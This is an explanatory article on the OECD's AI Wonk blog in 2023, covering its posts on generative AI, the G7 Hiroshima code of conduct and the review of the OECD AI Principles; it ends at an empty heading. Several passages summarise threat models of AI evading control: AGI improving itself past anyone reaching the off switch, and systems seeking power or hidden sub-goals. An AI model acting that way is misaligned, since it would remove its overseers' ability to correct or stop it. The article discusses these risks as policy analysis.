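# The OECD's AI Wonk Blog in 2023: Generative AI, the Hiroshima Process and a New Definition of AI

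## What the AI Wonk is and what it published in 2023

The AI Wonk is a blog about artificial intelligence (AI) policy on OECD.AI, the online AI policy observatory of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It published 48 posts in 2023, the first full year after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Governments were working out what to do about generative AI, which produces new content, such as text, images or video, in response to prompts. That year the OECD helped the G7, a group of seven large democracies, write a code of conduct for AI developers. It also reviewed how countries were applying its 2019 AI Principles, rewrote its definition of an AI system and opened a public monitor of AI incidents.

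### The OECD, its observatory and its Principles

The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris with 38 member countries, most of them rich democracies. It does not pass laws. Member governments meet in a Council and in specialised committees, and a permanent staff, the secretariat, supplies them with statistics, comparisons of national policy and draft recommendations. Governments adopt an OECD definition because they find it useful or because their trading partners already use it.

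OECD.AI opened in 2020. Its core is a database of AI policies from almost 70 countries, which officials drafting a national strategy can use to see what others have tried. In Japan SPOTLIGHT's *Interview with Jerry Sheehan, Director for Science, Technology and Innovation, OECD* (2024), Sheehan said the site also gathers data on research investment, venture capital, AI skills and job requirements. The *Executive Summary* of one outside study of government AI programmes calls the site "the world's best source" on public policies for AI. The study used the database to examine whether governments evaluate those policies.

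The OECD AI Principles are the text that the observatory exists to promote. The OECD Council adopted them on 22 May 2019 as a Recommendation, which commits governments politically but does not bind them in law. The OECD describes it as the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and leaders of the G20, a wider group of large economies, welcomed a set of principles drawn from it a month later. Five principles set out values for everyone who builds or operates AI, and five recommendations address governments. In the version that applied in 2023, which the OECD (2024) reproduced in its later account of the text, they covered these subjects:

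| Values-based principles | Recommendations to governments |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Well-being, sustainability and growth that benefits everyone | 2.1 Funding research on AI |
| 1.2 Fairness and respect for human values | 2.2 Supporting the digital infrastructure that AI needs |
| 1.3 Transparency about AI systems and explanations of their results | 2.3 Creating policy conditions that support AI |
| 1.4 Systems that are safe, secure and robust | 2.4 Developing people's skills and preparing workers for change |
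| 1.5 Accountability | 2.5 Working with other countries on trustworthy AI |

The Council changed the definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised the text more broadly in 2024. Principle 1.2, for instance, now names human rights, democratic values and privacy in its heading. The ten principles are so general that few people object to any of them. People start to disagree over specifics, such as what "transparency" requires of a particular company with a particular model, and a blog is useful for discussing roughly that kind of question.

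### Who writes the blog, and for whom they speak

For most of its history, the blog has described itself as a place where the OECD's network of AI experts and guest contributors share experience and research. Its front page, *The AI Wonk*, still called it "an ongoing conversation about the OECD AI Principles" as late as September 2026. By November the page was titled *The AI Wonk Blog*, and its description no longer mentioned the Principles but offered evidence and analysis on AI developments generally.

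The expert network dates from 2020 and draws on governments, companies, universities and civil society. The blog's contributors in 2023 were about as mixed. Lucia Russo and Noah Oder of the OECD wrote the post on the four-year review of the Principles. Otto Barten, an engineer who founded the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam, wrote in January about efforts to keep AI from threatening human survival. Holistic AI, a company that sells AI risk management, argued in a post that businesses should adopt an AI risk management framework. In April, the blog published an interview with Changpeng Zhao, then chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

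Many posts also carry a label for the kind of author, such as "Government", "Civil society" or "Intergovernmental". The labels are only a rough guide. "Government" appears on both a 2026 post by an OECD working group and *Generative AI: Unlocking opportunities for India's future*, a first-person essay about being stranded in Geneva by an Indian phone company and drafting a legal complaint with a ChatGPT-based tool.

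Every post ends with a disclaimer that the opinions are "solely those of the authors" and not the official position of the OECD or its member governments. Newer versions also mention the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that merged its work with the OECD's in July 2024. The disclaimer is easy to apply to a guest post, since publication shows only that the editors thought the piece worth running. A company that recommends risk management frameworks while selling help with them may still be right, but the OECD's name at the top of the page doesn't make its argument any stronger.

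The disclaimer also covers the secretariat's own posts, a point readers miss more easily. OECD staff know the organisation's work from the inside, and their posts are often the quickest way to find out what a new OECD text is for, but they cannot commit the member governments. The Recommendation itself sets out what governments have agreed.

### Counting the posts

The figure of 48 comes from *2023: A pioneering year for AI and the OECD*, a review that the OECD.AI team published on 9 January 2024. The blog is a small part of the review, which also lists a catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI that opened in March and held 700 tools by the end of the year, a web portal on generative AI, a session at the COP28 climate conference and attendance at the UK's AI Safety Summit. The team is describing its own work and gives little information about results, apart from crediting the definition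 of AI with shaping work in Brazil, the EU and the US.

The observatory's topic pages list 46 posts dated 2023. An undated post on women in technology appears between posts from February and March, so it is probably also from 2023. Including it brings the total to 47, one fewer than the team's count. July was the busiest month, with eight posts, while February and June had one dated post each.

The table below sorts the 46 posts by main subject, based on the archive's one-line summary of each. In the table, "foundation model" means a large model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many uses, and "frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Several posts would fit two rows, so another reader's count for each row could differ by one or two.

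| Main subject | Posts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generative, foundation and frontier models | 9 | Language models (13 April); ownership of AI-generated work (6 June) |
| Law, regulation and national policy | 9 | India (30 January); Canada (1 March); regulatory sandboxes (31 May) |
| Risk management, safety, security and ethics | 7 | Existential risk (26 January); audits (19 December) |
| Work, skills and inclusion | 5 | Women's economic empowerment (8 March); disability (17 May) |
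| Energy, climate and water | 4 | AI against climate change (30 May); AI's water use (30 November) |
| The OECD's own instruments | 4 | Review of the Principles (31 October); new definition of AI (29 November) |
| Data and privacy | 3 | Immersive technologies (27 March); synthetic data (25 May) |
| Health and blockchain | 3 | AI in health (1 August); blockchain in healthcare (20 September) |
| Other | 2 | AI and research productivity (21 November) |

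### Did generative AI dominate the year?

The OECD.AI team's review gives the impression that the blog's 48 posts in 2023 were responses to generative AI. It reports the count under the heading "Responses to generative AI", next to a sentence about ChatGPT taking centre stage. The archive partly supports this, as the OECD lists 21 posts from 2023 under the "generative AI" tag, close to half of the total. The first is dated 13 April, more than four months after ChatGPT came out.

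But the tag is a poor measure. Three of the 21 posts are about the carbon emissions or water consumption of AI and its data. Another is about using synthetic data to fight crime without giving up privacy, and another is about US AI policy as a whole. The posts announcing the incidents monitor and explaining the new definition also have the tag, though the monitor and the definition apply to all kinds of AI. A post on EU rules for digital platforms is tagged as both generative AI and health. The tag also appears on a post from April 2022, months before ChatGPT existed, with advice on shrinking the carbon footprint of machine learning. But a long post of 20 July on how the EU should handle foundation models lacks the tag, although generative AI products run on these models.

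How large the share looks therefore depends on the reading:

| Reading | Posts | Share of all 46 | Share of the 37 since 13 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: every tagged post, plus the one on foundation models | 22 | 48% | 59% |
| The tag as it stands | 21 | 46% | 57% |
| Middle: the strict set, plus five tagged posts on broad topics | 14 | 30% | 38% |
| Strict: generative, foundation or frontier models are the main subject | 9 | 20% | 24% |

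The middle row adds five posts because their one-line summaries may leave out a focus on generative AI. These posts cover attacks involving AI, the demand for data, AI's effect on politics and the courts, reliability engineering, and an open discussion of AI's benefits and risks. Any of them may have been about chatbots throughout. Even if all five were, generative AI was the main subject of fewer than a third of the year's posts. On the strict reading, it ties for first place with law and national policy.

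Generative AI did dominate the summer, with six of the nine posts strictly about it appearing between 5 July and 25 August. From September to December the blog published 15 posts. Only one, on transparency about AI-generated content, was plainly about generative AI, yet 10 carry the tag. By autumn the people filing the posts seem to have been using "generative AI" as a label for AI policy in general, perhaps because readers were searching for it, or because by then hardly anyone wrote about AI and data, or AI and elections, without mentioning ChatGPT.

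### What the rest was about

*Regulatory sandboxes can facilitate experimentation in artificial intelligence* is a typical post for the blog. It previews an OECD report and ties it to one of the Principles, in this case 2.3. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets selected firms test a new product under relaxed rules for a limited time, and both adjust as they go. The firm gets a licence exemption, a waiver or extra guidance, and reaches the market sooner. The regulator learns whether existing law is adequate for the product before anyone rewrites that law.

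The staff took their example from financial technology, where EU sandboxes commonly ask applicants to show that a product is new, could benefit consumers, is ready for testing and fits badly into the existing rules. They also warned that a poorly specified sandbox can harm competition, consumers and data protection. Applying the idea to AI is harder because an AI product may concern the data protection authority, the competition authority and a sector regulator at once, while a payments app falls mainly under financial regulators. The staff's first recommendation to policymakers is therefore to get these bodies to work together.

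India was the subject of three posts, more than any other country. *AI for All*, published on 30 January under the "Government" label, presents the country as an alternative to the "arms race" between the United States and China. Much of the post describes digital infrastructure that is not AI, namely the biometric identity system Aadhaar and a mobile payment system that handled nearly 6 billion transactions a month by November 2022. The AI tools it then describes are modest and specific. One app from the state of Tamil Nadu detects cataracts where eye doctors are scarce. Another lets a farmer photograph a diseased crop and receive a text message in Tamil naming the pest and a remedy. The post is useful as a catalogue of what an Indian official might point to with pride, but it leaves out the long dispute in India over Aadhaar's effect on privacy and on people whom the system wrongly shuts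 out of benefits. A reader who skipped the label and the disclaimer could take it for an OECD assessment.

Two days later Jacqueline Lessoff, Besher Massri and Luis Aranda used the observatory's data to look at AI skills in India. They tracked activity on the software site GitHub, the programming forum Stack Overflow and the professional network LinkedIn, and found strong growth since the government published its AI strategy in 2018. They read this as a sign that the strategy had helped people acquire skills. The data don't establish this, because interest in AI was rising in many countries over those years, with and without a strategy, and the growth in India may have had other causes.

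*AI Act and disability-centred policy*, posted on 17 May, discusses AI bias against people with disabilities, which tends to get less attention than bias related to ethnicity and skin tone. Face recognition can fail on a person with facial differences, and speech recognition on someone with a speech impairment. The post covers the risks of wrong identification, discrimination in hiring and, at the extreme, danger to life.

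The blog published both sceptical and enthusiastic posts about AI in health. The summary of the 1 August post compares medical AI to self-driving cars, whose benefits are "always five years away". Seven weeks later, another post described the "immense promise" of combining AI with blockchain, the shared ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies, in healthcare. In March the blog had run a video series on blockchain's place in "web3", a proposed version of the internet built on such ledgers.

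## What the posts argued about generative AI

The blog turned to generative AI on 13 April 2023, when OECD staff posted *As language models and generative AI take the world by storm* to introduce the OECD's longer report, *AI language models* (2023). Guest authors wrote most of the later posts on the subject. Some wanted governments to restrict who can build powerful models, and others wanted to make such models as widely available as possible.

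### Language models as the OECD staff saw them

The staff described a language model as a statistical predictor that learns from vast amounts of text to estimate which words are likely to come next in a sequence. Most of the risks in the post follow from this description. Likely text can be false, and a model trained on people's writing may also reproduce their prejudices and confidential information.

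The staff first argued that many language models are neural networks so complex that even their developers can't explain how they arrive at a given output, which makes the models hard to predict and constrain. Under OECD Principle 1.4, AI systems should function appropriately in normal use and in foreseeable misuse. That standard is hard to apply when developers can't foresee much of what their models will do. The problem gets worse when firms build on other people's models, because they usually know little about the data and companies behind them. When something goes wrong, nobody can easily tell who could have prevented it.

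Training data brings more familiar risks, because it can contain biases, confidential information about individuals and intellectual property, all of which can resurface in a model's answers. Models also hallucinate, giving wrong answers in convincing prose. The staff worried that people would rely on answers they ought to check, and that propagandists would use the same fluency to write a different lie for each reader. Fact-checkers can do little about such lies because each one goes to a single person rather than to thousands.

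In the report's summary, the staff also asked whether powerful models should be able to send emails, make purchases and post on social media, "as opposed to their current use as passive question-answering systems", and suggested that such models might need guardrails. In the blog post, they repeated the concern but did not mention guardrails. They added that a model that only answers questions can already affect the world by changing people's opinions or giving them bad medical advice, just as political leaders and dictators act mainly through language.

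That question is now out of date because developers went ahead, and by 2026 agents built on language models were carrying out tasks with growing autonomy. The post's evidence of capability is also dated. GPT-4's "human-level performance" on several standardised tests was striking in April 2023, but far stronger models have since replaced it. The report used GPT-3, already an old model, as its worked example for classifying a language model, and its remark that deployment was at "a relatively early stage" no longer holds. The argument from opacity holds up better because it depends on how well people understand the models, not on how well the models perform.

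The staff were less definite about what policy makers should do. They wanted governments to encourage quality controls and standards suited to each use, and to support digital text collections for minority languages. They also wanted research into cheaper and less polluting computing, new thinking about education, and international co-operation. But the list includes no test that a model must pass before release. Several guest authors made more specific demands.

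In September, Lorenz, Perset and Berryhill (2023), in *Initial policy considerations for generative artificial intelligence*, widened the subject from language to generative AI as a whole. They listed bias, disinformation, uncertainty over copyright and shifts in the labour market, and warned that the consequences could extend to distorted markets and incitement to violence. On its topic page, *Generative AI Issues*, the OECD also raises the possibility of systems that seek power or pursue hidden sub-goals. A guest post in January had already covered loss of control over AI.

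### Whether anyone can keep frontier AI safe

That post was *Artificial General Intelligence*, which Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory published on 26 January. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers may build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as intelligent as humans, perhaps soon and perhaps by accident. People learned to fly without fully understanding lift, and at least 72 projects were trying to create AGI.
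2. An AGI could improve itself again and again, and so become far more intelligent than its makers.
3. Nobody knows how to make such a system share human values, and researchers don't agree on how to proceed.
4. The improvement might happen too fast for anyone to notice and reach the off switch, so trial and error is too dangerous.
5. Developers should therefore not build AGI unless they can show it is safe. As computing gets cheaper, small teams will be able to try, and regulators may be unable to watch them all. That leaves some form of control over hardware, which would need global agreement.

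Barten admitted that innovation usually comes in fits and starts, which might leave time to remove fatal flaws. If each system is only a little more capable than the last, people can test one before building the next, and step 4 is much weaker.

An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, disputes a more basic premise of the argument. It argues that software becomes unsafe when it grows so complex that nobody understands what it should and should not do, and so nobody can sign off on its quality. On this account, the inherent safety risks of complex models have nothing to do with intelligence or outsmarting people. The OECD staff made a similar point about opacity, and this reasoning favours better software assurance over controls on chips. But it doesn't resolve Barten's worry, since a system that nobody can sign off on is more dangerous if it is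 also very capable.

Barten also complained that international organisations were neglecting existential risk. The OECD was a partial exception. In October 2022, its AI and foresight units held a closed expert workshop on future AI risks as part of a wider project on existential risks, according to notes published later (OECD, 2023). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a more developed form of hardware control, through a treaty that would require strict oversight of any AI development above a set amount of computing power and allow a network of AI safety institutes to order a pause.

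On 5 July Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, which works on AI risk management, called for "unprecedented safety measures" in developing frontier AI. By 2025 Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic had published safety frameworks with thresholds at which they would consider a risk unacceptable, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. By then the OECD had also held a public consultation on such thresholds. Letting companies set their own thresholds is still much weaker than requiring them to prove safety first, as Barten wanted.

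DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used its post of 13 July to suggest how governments could oversee frontier models without stopping their development. It reasoned that people could misuse capabilities such as automated chemistry and biology research, and that the response had to be international and had to narrow the digital divide between countries. It set out four institutions:

| Institution | Task |
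|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build agreement among governments on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI |
| Advanced AI Governance Organisation | Set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give underserved societies access to advanced AI through a public-private partnership |
| AI safety project | Give leading researchers computing power and models for technical safety work |

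DeepMind called the four complementary, but two of them could easily conflict. The Collaborative would spread access to advanced AI, which would give more people the chance to misuse it and make the Governance Organisation's job harder. Membership is a bigger difficulty, because a government that expects to gain an advantage from AI has good reason to stay out of any body that could inspect it, and the governments with the most to gain are the ones such a body most needs. DeepMind itself described the regime whose rules the Governance Organisation might monitor as "theoretical".

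In November 2024, AI still had no equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, a later OECD.AI post, describes a patchwork of safety institutes, scientific reports and declarations in its place.

### Regulating models or opening them up

In 2023 the EU had to decide what its AI Act should require of foundation models, and the blog's post of 20 July on "systemic" foundation models appeared during that debate. The European Parliament wanted every provider to test its models and, with help from independent experts, to identify and reduce the risks it could reasonably foresee. The case for this, as Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* explains, is that providers can't predict every use of their models but do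 know some of the weaknesses. OpenAI, for instance, knew that GPT-4's training data favoured certain languages, because more than 60 percent of websites are in English.

Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral AI rejected the whole approach in a statement reproduced in Willison (2023). He compared a foundation model to an engine, or to the programming language C. People can write malware in C, and governments respond by banning malware, not by regulating C. Mensch fairly points out that much of the harm depends on use, but the comparison with C is weaker, because C follows a published specification and nobody can write down in advance everything a language model will do. He also had a commercial interest in how models were regulated.

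The EU went ahead with its AI Act. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the Act would apply from 2 August 2025 to foundation models and to models with systemic risks, which face tougher obligations, and that companies had a further year to comply. Fines for violations can reach 35 million euros or 7% of a company's global turnover.

BigCode, a scientific collaboration that builds language models for writing software, favoured openness over outside regulation. In *BigCode*, posted on 8 August, its members argued that programmers should have a say in how developers use their work, because these models learn from code that programmers have shared. To have that say, they argued, programmers need to see the training data. So BigCode published its dataset, The Stack, with a tool that lets programmers check whether their code is in it and ask to have it removed. Another tool compares a model's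 output with the dataset so that users can credit the original author.

BigCode acknowledged that some programmers who wanted to opt out could not do so while the models were in training, and that removing particular information from a trained model remains a technical challenge. The project has kept updating the dataset, but the updates only help with later models. An opt-out also puts the work on programmers, many of whom may never have heard of The Stack.

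The post unintentionally shows that openness lets readers check claims about carbon emissions. BigCode published the figures behind its estimates, whereas few readers could check a company's claims about a closed model in this way. Training the smaller model, SantaCoder, used 4,285 kilowatt-hours in Montreal, at 0.029 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. Adding the 20% that BigCode says it allowed for data centre overheads gives 149 kilograms. The post gives 124, which leaves out the allowance. Training the larger StarCoderBase produced 16.68 tonnes. BigCode said the data centre's location was an important factor. Electricity in Oregon, where StarCoderBase was trained, was about five times as carbon-intensive as in Montreal, but StarCoderBase also used 21 times as much electricity.

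BigCode released its models royalty-free under a licence that forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a model to pass on similar restrictions. The most serious objection to this approach is that if someone ignores the licence, BigCode may have grounds to complain but can't take the model back. BigCode was trying to bring about the future Barten feared, in which small teams could experiment with powerful models. In January 2025 people were still arguing over whether developers should publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and one of the blog's own contributors had opposed publishing them.

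### Who owns AI-generated work, and who can recognise it

On 6 June, Lee Tiedrich's *When AI generates work, standard contractual terms can help generate value* addressed a problem for companies that create things with AI. Suppose a company builds a model to design car brakes. Some of the code belongs to other firms, and the training data come from the company, its suppliers and the public web. Customers then query the model, perhaps with prompts a specialist wrote for them, and get a patentable design for a brake component.

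When AI generates an invention, it is hard to say who the inventor is. Many patent offices, including those of the US and the UK, require a human inventor, while South Africa accepts an AI. Copyright is also unsettled. The US Copyright Office refused to protect the AI-generated images in the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* but protected the text and the human author's arrangement of the material.

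Tiedrich proposed that parties use contracts to settle what the law leaves open, because uncertain ownership makes investment riskier. Standard terms would spare small firms long negotiations with stronger partners. Tiedrich said the work should begin with shared definitions, so that a contract can treat a trained model differently from an untrained one, or from its outputs.

This works well enough between the people who sign. But if no human invented the brake component, there may be no patent, and a competitor who buys a car and copies the part has not broken any contract. OpenAI's terms of use, which Tiedrich quoted as an example, have the same limit, because they give the user all of OpenAI's rights in an output, and in some cases OpenAI may have none. Tiedrich recommended involving humans enough to qualify for protection, or relying on trade secrets. Trade secrecy is not much use, though,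 for a part that anyone can take off a car and measure. The contracts also leave out the people whose data the company scraped from the web.

The basic legal questions remained unresolved. *From co-generated data to generative AI* (2024), commissioned by the Global Partnership on AI, examines what rights might be involved in six cases of joint creation. The OECD's later paper, *Intellectual property issues in artificial intelligence trained on scraped data*, offers only "preliminary considerations".

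Alistair Knott, a researcher in New Zealand, and his group at the Global Partnership used the blog on 4 December 2023 to call for a law barring companies from releasing a generative model to the public until they have demonstrated a reliable tool for detecting its output. They restated the proposal in January 2025, in *If reliable AI content detection tools become available, should we use them?* The group argued that society depends on lasting texts such as laws, contracts, scientific articles and news reports, and has institutions to keep them trustworthy. Generative AI weakens those institutions because people can now submit work they don't understand, and can produce far more of it. Most readers can no longer tell AI-generated text from human writing. The companies that build the models are best placed to help, since they can hide a statistical watermark in the output or keep a log of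 it, and only they see the prompts.

A reliable detector must catch AI-generated text without flagging human writing. Knott's group cited a Google DeepMind watermark for text that caught up to 95% of marked passages, but that figure doesn't measure how often human writing is wrongly flagged. The group also cited an estimate that AI generates 7% of news stories. Suppose a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 stories, it would flag about 67 correctly and 47 wrongly, so about two in five accusations would be false. That many false accusations would be hard to defend in a school, where Knott's group expected early adoption.

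Even a perfect detector would not settle what to tell readers. AlgoSoc points out in a piece on labelling that readers who see the label "AI-generated" often assume AI wrote the whole text, even when a person wrote it and used AI only to tidy it up.

Open models are a further obstacle because people who run a model on their own computers can switch off its watermark, and no company logs what they generate. Knott's group accepted this and sided with those who caution against releasing weights, which puts it in direct conflict with BigCode. It is hard to see how both could get what they want, at least for the most capable models. The EU took up part of the group's proposal in Article 50.2 of the AI Act, which requires providers to make sure that their systems' outputs are "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated".

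A 19 July post also invited readers to help build the Global Challenge to Build Trust in the Age of Generative AI, an international competition for ways to promote trust.

### Legal and farming advice in India

An essay on India, posted on 25 August, gives the blog's fullest account of who might benefit from generative AI. India has about one lawyer for every 1,800 people, and many lawyers won't take a case that pays little. LawBot Pro, which helped the author draft a complaint against a phone company, had more than 81,000 users. KissanGPT answered farmers' questions about irrigation and pests. Jugalbandi combined ChatGPT with translation models so that people could ask about government benefits in their own Indian language over WhatsApp and Telegram.

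The essay argues persuasively that the need exists, but it offers less evidence that the tools work, mostly user numbers and one complaint that got a good response. Its economic case is also loose, because it repeats a global estimate of 7 trillion dollars in a passage about India's prospects. The author mentioned hallucinations only in general terms. They matter more here than in most settings, because people who turn to a chatbot because they have no lawyer have nobody to check the answer. The developer may not be able to help much either. LawBot Pro runs on ChatGPT, so its creator was in the position that OECD staff had described in April, building on a model without seeing much of what went into it.

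People who ask chatbots like Jugalbandi about benefits or legal trouble reveal a good deal about themselves, and the ABA Journal reported that AI experts were worried about the chatbots' security and privacy. India passed a data protection law in August 2023, but it does not specifically cover AI.

The tools have spread since then. Police in Uttar Pradesh now run a platform where people, especially women, can describe an incident in Hindi or English and learn which laws apply, according to Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, which also notes that India has no dedicated AI legislation. *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services* (Babu and Ramadugo, 2026) describes an agent that gives smallholders advice by voice, even in remote areas. Much of the development work went into recognising speech accurately, using the farmers' own terms and making the conversation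 natural. Babu and Ramadugo expect the service's long-term success to depend on trust, careful handling of data and involving local experts and farmers.

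## The G7 Hiroshima Process and the four-year review of the OECD AI Principles

Guest contributors to the blog debated hardware controls, licences and watermarks, but the international agreements governments reached in 2023 were voluntary. The G7 drew up a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The OECD reviewed what countries had done to implement the AI Principles they had accepted since 2019. No court can enforce the code or the Principles, so their effect depends a good deal on whether outsiders can tell who is following them.

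### How the G7 arrived at a code

The Hiroshima AI Process began under Japan's G7 presidency. Digital ministers discussed responsible AI on 29 and 30 April 2023. At their summit in Hiroshima from 19 to 21 May, the leaders announced a working group on generative AI to tackle issues "from copyright to disinformation", as the Irish broadcaster RTÉ put it. They also wanted an early survey of the opportunities and risks, which the OECD carried out over the summer.

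On 7 September the ministers endorsed the OECD's survey and promised guiding principles and a code of conduct. They called the code "one of the most urgent priorities for global society" (G7, 2023). In their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) of 30 October, the leaders welcomed both texts and called on developers to commit to the code. In December the ministers adopted a wider policy framework, which the leaders then endorsed, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). This framework included principles for everyone who designs, deploys or uses advanced AI, while the October texts were for developers only.

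The seven governments took only five months to get from the summit to the code of conduct. It probably helped that none of them had to change a law, since the September statement let each jurisdiction apply the principles through legislation, voluntary commitments or both.

### What governments told the OECD

The OECD sent a questionnaire to G7 members, and *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (OECD, 2023) presents the results as a snapshot of the first half of the year. The ministers drew on it in September. The opportunities they named included productivity, innovation and entrepreneurship, healthcare and responding to the climate crisis. Their longer list of concerns included transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, security and safety. They gave no ranking or vote counts. A ranking would have been fragile anyway, since only seven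 countries and the EU could respond and one government's change of mind could reorder it.

In December 2023 the OECD put questions from the same survey to a larger group, the countries that had accepted the AI Principles. It asked each government to pick five opportunities and five risks from a ready-made list. Productivity gains ranked first among the opportunities, closely followed by better healthcare and by innovation and entrepreneurship. In its report to the Council the following April, the OECD (2024) wrote that "most" of these countries saw threats to cybersecurity and disinformation as the main risks. But according to the notes under the charts, only 17 respondents answered the question on opportunities and only seven answered the one on risks, which is too few to support a claim about most of the 46 countries that had accepted the Principles.

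### What a developer takes on

The code of conduct lists 11 actions for developers to take over the life of an AI system. The September statement had already listed ten possible principles for developers and left copyright and data protection for further work. The table paraphrases those ten principles and adds what someone outside the company could realistically check.

| Draft action, September 2023 | What an outsider could check |
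|---|---|
| Take safety measures before release | Only what the developer chooses to publish |
| Find and fix weaknesses after release | Whether known faults persist |
| Report capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | The report itself, though not what it leaves out |
| Share information with governments, researchers and civil society | Little, unless the recipients speak up |
| Develop and disclose risk management plans | The plan, but not whether staff follow it |
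| Invest in security, including against insiders | Almost nothing until there is a breach |
| Help users identify AI-generated content | A good deal, if the detection tool is public |
| Prioritise research on risks | Published papers, but not the share of the budget |
| Prioritise AI for problems such as climate and health | Products, though almost any company can point to one |
| Support international technical standards | Participation in standards bodies |

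The third action is among the easiest to check. For example, a company about to release a model that answers legal questions should publish what the model can do, such as summarising a contract in English, and where it falls short, perhaps by inventing court cases or giving worse answers in Tamil. It should also list appropriate uses, which might include helping a lawyer with a first draft, and inappropriate ones, which might include acting as the only adviser to a tenant facing eviction.

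All this should ensure "sufficient transparency", but the ministers did not say what would be sufficient. A lawyer choosing a product would want error rates for particular tasks, and a regulator would want to know how the company measured them. The company could instead publish a page warning that the model sometimes makes mistakes and is unsuitable for high-risk uses, and claim to have followed the code. Publishing nothing would plainly break the company's commitment, but it is much harder to show that a vague page does. Readers also can't see the faults that the company found and left out.

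The leaders' October statement did not name anyone to check compliance with the code. It also did not create a list of the organisations that had committed to it, so at first it was hard for outsiders to know whose compliance to check.

### The blog's silence, and the review

Judging by the archive's one-line summaries, none of the 46 dated posts from 2023 had the Hiroshima Process as its main subject, although it was one of the OECD's most prominent projects that year. The closest was the 19 July invitation to join the Global Challenge to Build Trust in the Age of Generative AI, which the G7 ministers welcomed in September. Staff may have preferred not to comment during the negotiations, but that wouldn't explain the lack of posts after 30 October.

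On 31 October, the day after the G7 leaders' statement, Lucia Russo and Noah Oder wrote a post about the OECD's review of how countries had applied the Principles. The review, *The state of implementation of the OECD AI Principles four years on* (OECD, 2023), had come out four days earlier and covered policies that countries had reported to OECD.AI by May 2023. It described national AI strategies, the bodies that oversee them and the expert groups that advise on them, and gave examples of policies for each of the ten Principles. The cut-off came only about six months after ChatGPT's release, so the review could include little of what governments did in response.

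Governments supply the information through an official contact in each jurisdiction, whom the OECD invites twice a year to report new policies on a structured form. The form includes fields for the budget and the groups that a policy is meant to reach. By January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, of which 850 came from the EU and the 46 countries that had accepted the Principles. These countries were the OECD's 38 members and eight others, including Brazil, Egypt, Singapore and Ukraine. Forty-one of the 46 had a national AI strategy and three were writing one. In 2017 only a few countries anywhere had a strategy.

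The review also compared regulatory approaches, including ethics frameworks, AI-specific laws and regulatory sandboxes. These affect companies in very different ways, which a count of initiatives doesn't show. A company may ignore the advice in an ethics framework, but breaking a law can bring penalties, and a sandbox temporarily loosens the rules.

### Does a count of policies measure anything?

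The review counts policies, which a government can adopt without changing anything. The best defence of counting them is that governments that accept an OECD recommendation are expected to "endeavor to implement" it, as JD Supra's *AI Watch* explains. A published strategy with a budget and a responsible ministry is decent evidence that a government is trying. The OECD Council had also asked for a report on implementation within five years, and a database of policies is a sensible place to start one.

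But in 2024 the OECD went further and argued that the large number of initiatives, and how directly the Principles applied to them, demonstrated governments' commitment to implementing the Principles. Some of the growth in policies may only reflect better reporting, because more countries were also sending in information. And many governments would surely have written an AI strategy after 2017 even without the OECD, since AI was becoming important to their economies.

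The evidence is more convincing where a government visibly used the OECD's text. Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye told the OECD that they had built their national strategies partly on the Principles. Denmark and Ireland put the Principles into guidelines for their public sectors, and the UK and Israel have cross-sector principles that closely reflect them. These cases are good evidence that the Principles influenced other documents, but they don't show whether Danish agencies, for example, treat people more fairly as a result.

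To learn that, governments would have to evaluate their policies, but the OECD's report describes monitoring and evaluation mechanisms as "still rare". It cites Canada as a country that set up an observatory to follow its own strategy. Aaronson (2023), in *Building Trust in AI*, asked whether such evaluations exist and whether they are useful, credible and independent. For example, Principle 2.4 asks governments to prepare workers for change, and a government could report a dozen training schemes without knowing whether anyone who took part found better work. The OECD concluded in its review of this Principle that governments needed to do more to monitor AI's effect on the number and quality of jobs.

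Most governments that answered the December questionnaire reported positive outcomes from the Principles, and a few were neutral. Some said their main difficulty was turning the general principles into practical measures, and some lacked technical knowledge or money. Several thought that dealing with AI's risks would also require additional measures such as regulation. One wanted more work on whether the Principles were effective at all, particularly for frontier AI.

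### The 2024 revision

The OECD's report went to a meeting of ministers on 2 and 3 May 2024, and governments updated the Principles that month. The report had called the Recommendation "fit for purpose overall" but proposed specific changes, several of them prompted by generative AI. It suggested that the revised text address misinformation and disinformation, and cover both deliberate misuse and uses the developer did not intend. The text should also be clearer about what information organisations should disclose, and provide for ways to deal with a system that causes harm or behaves in undesired ways. The OECD also wanted to move risk management under the Principle on accountability. The law firm Hogan Lovells summarises the result as new references to misinformation and disinformation, the rule of law and bias.

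These changes brought the text up to date but did less to address the complaint that it was too general. Governments still had to work out for themselves how to turn a principle like "transparency" into rules for banks or hospitals. They had asked for sector guidance, technical standards and training to help with this, which a single text covering every sector, like the Recommendation, can't easily provide.

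### Asking organisations to report

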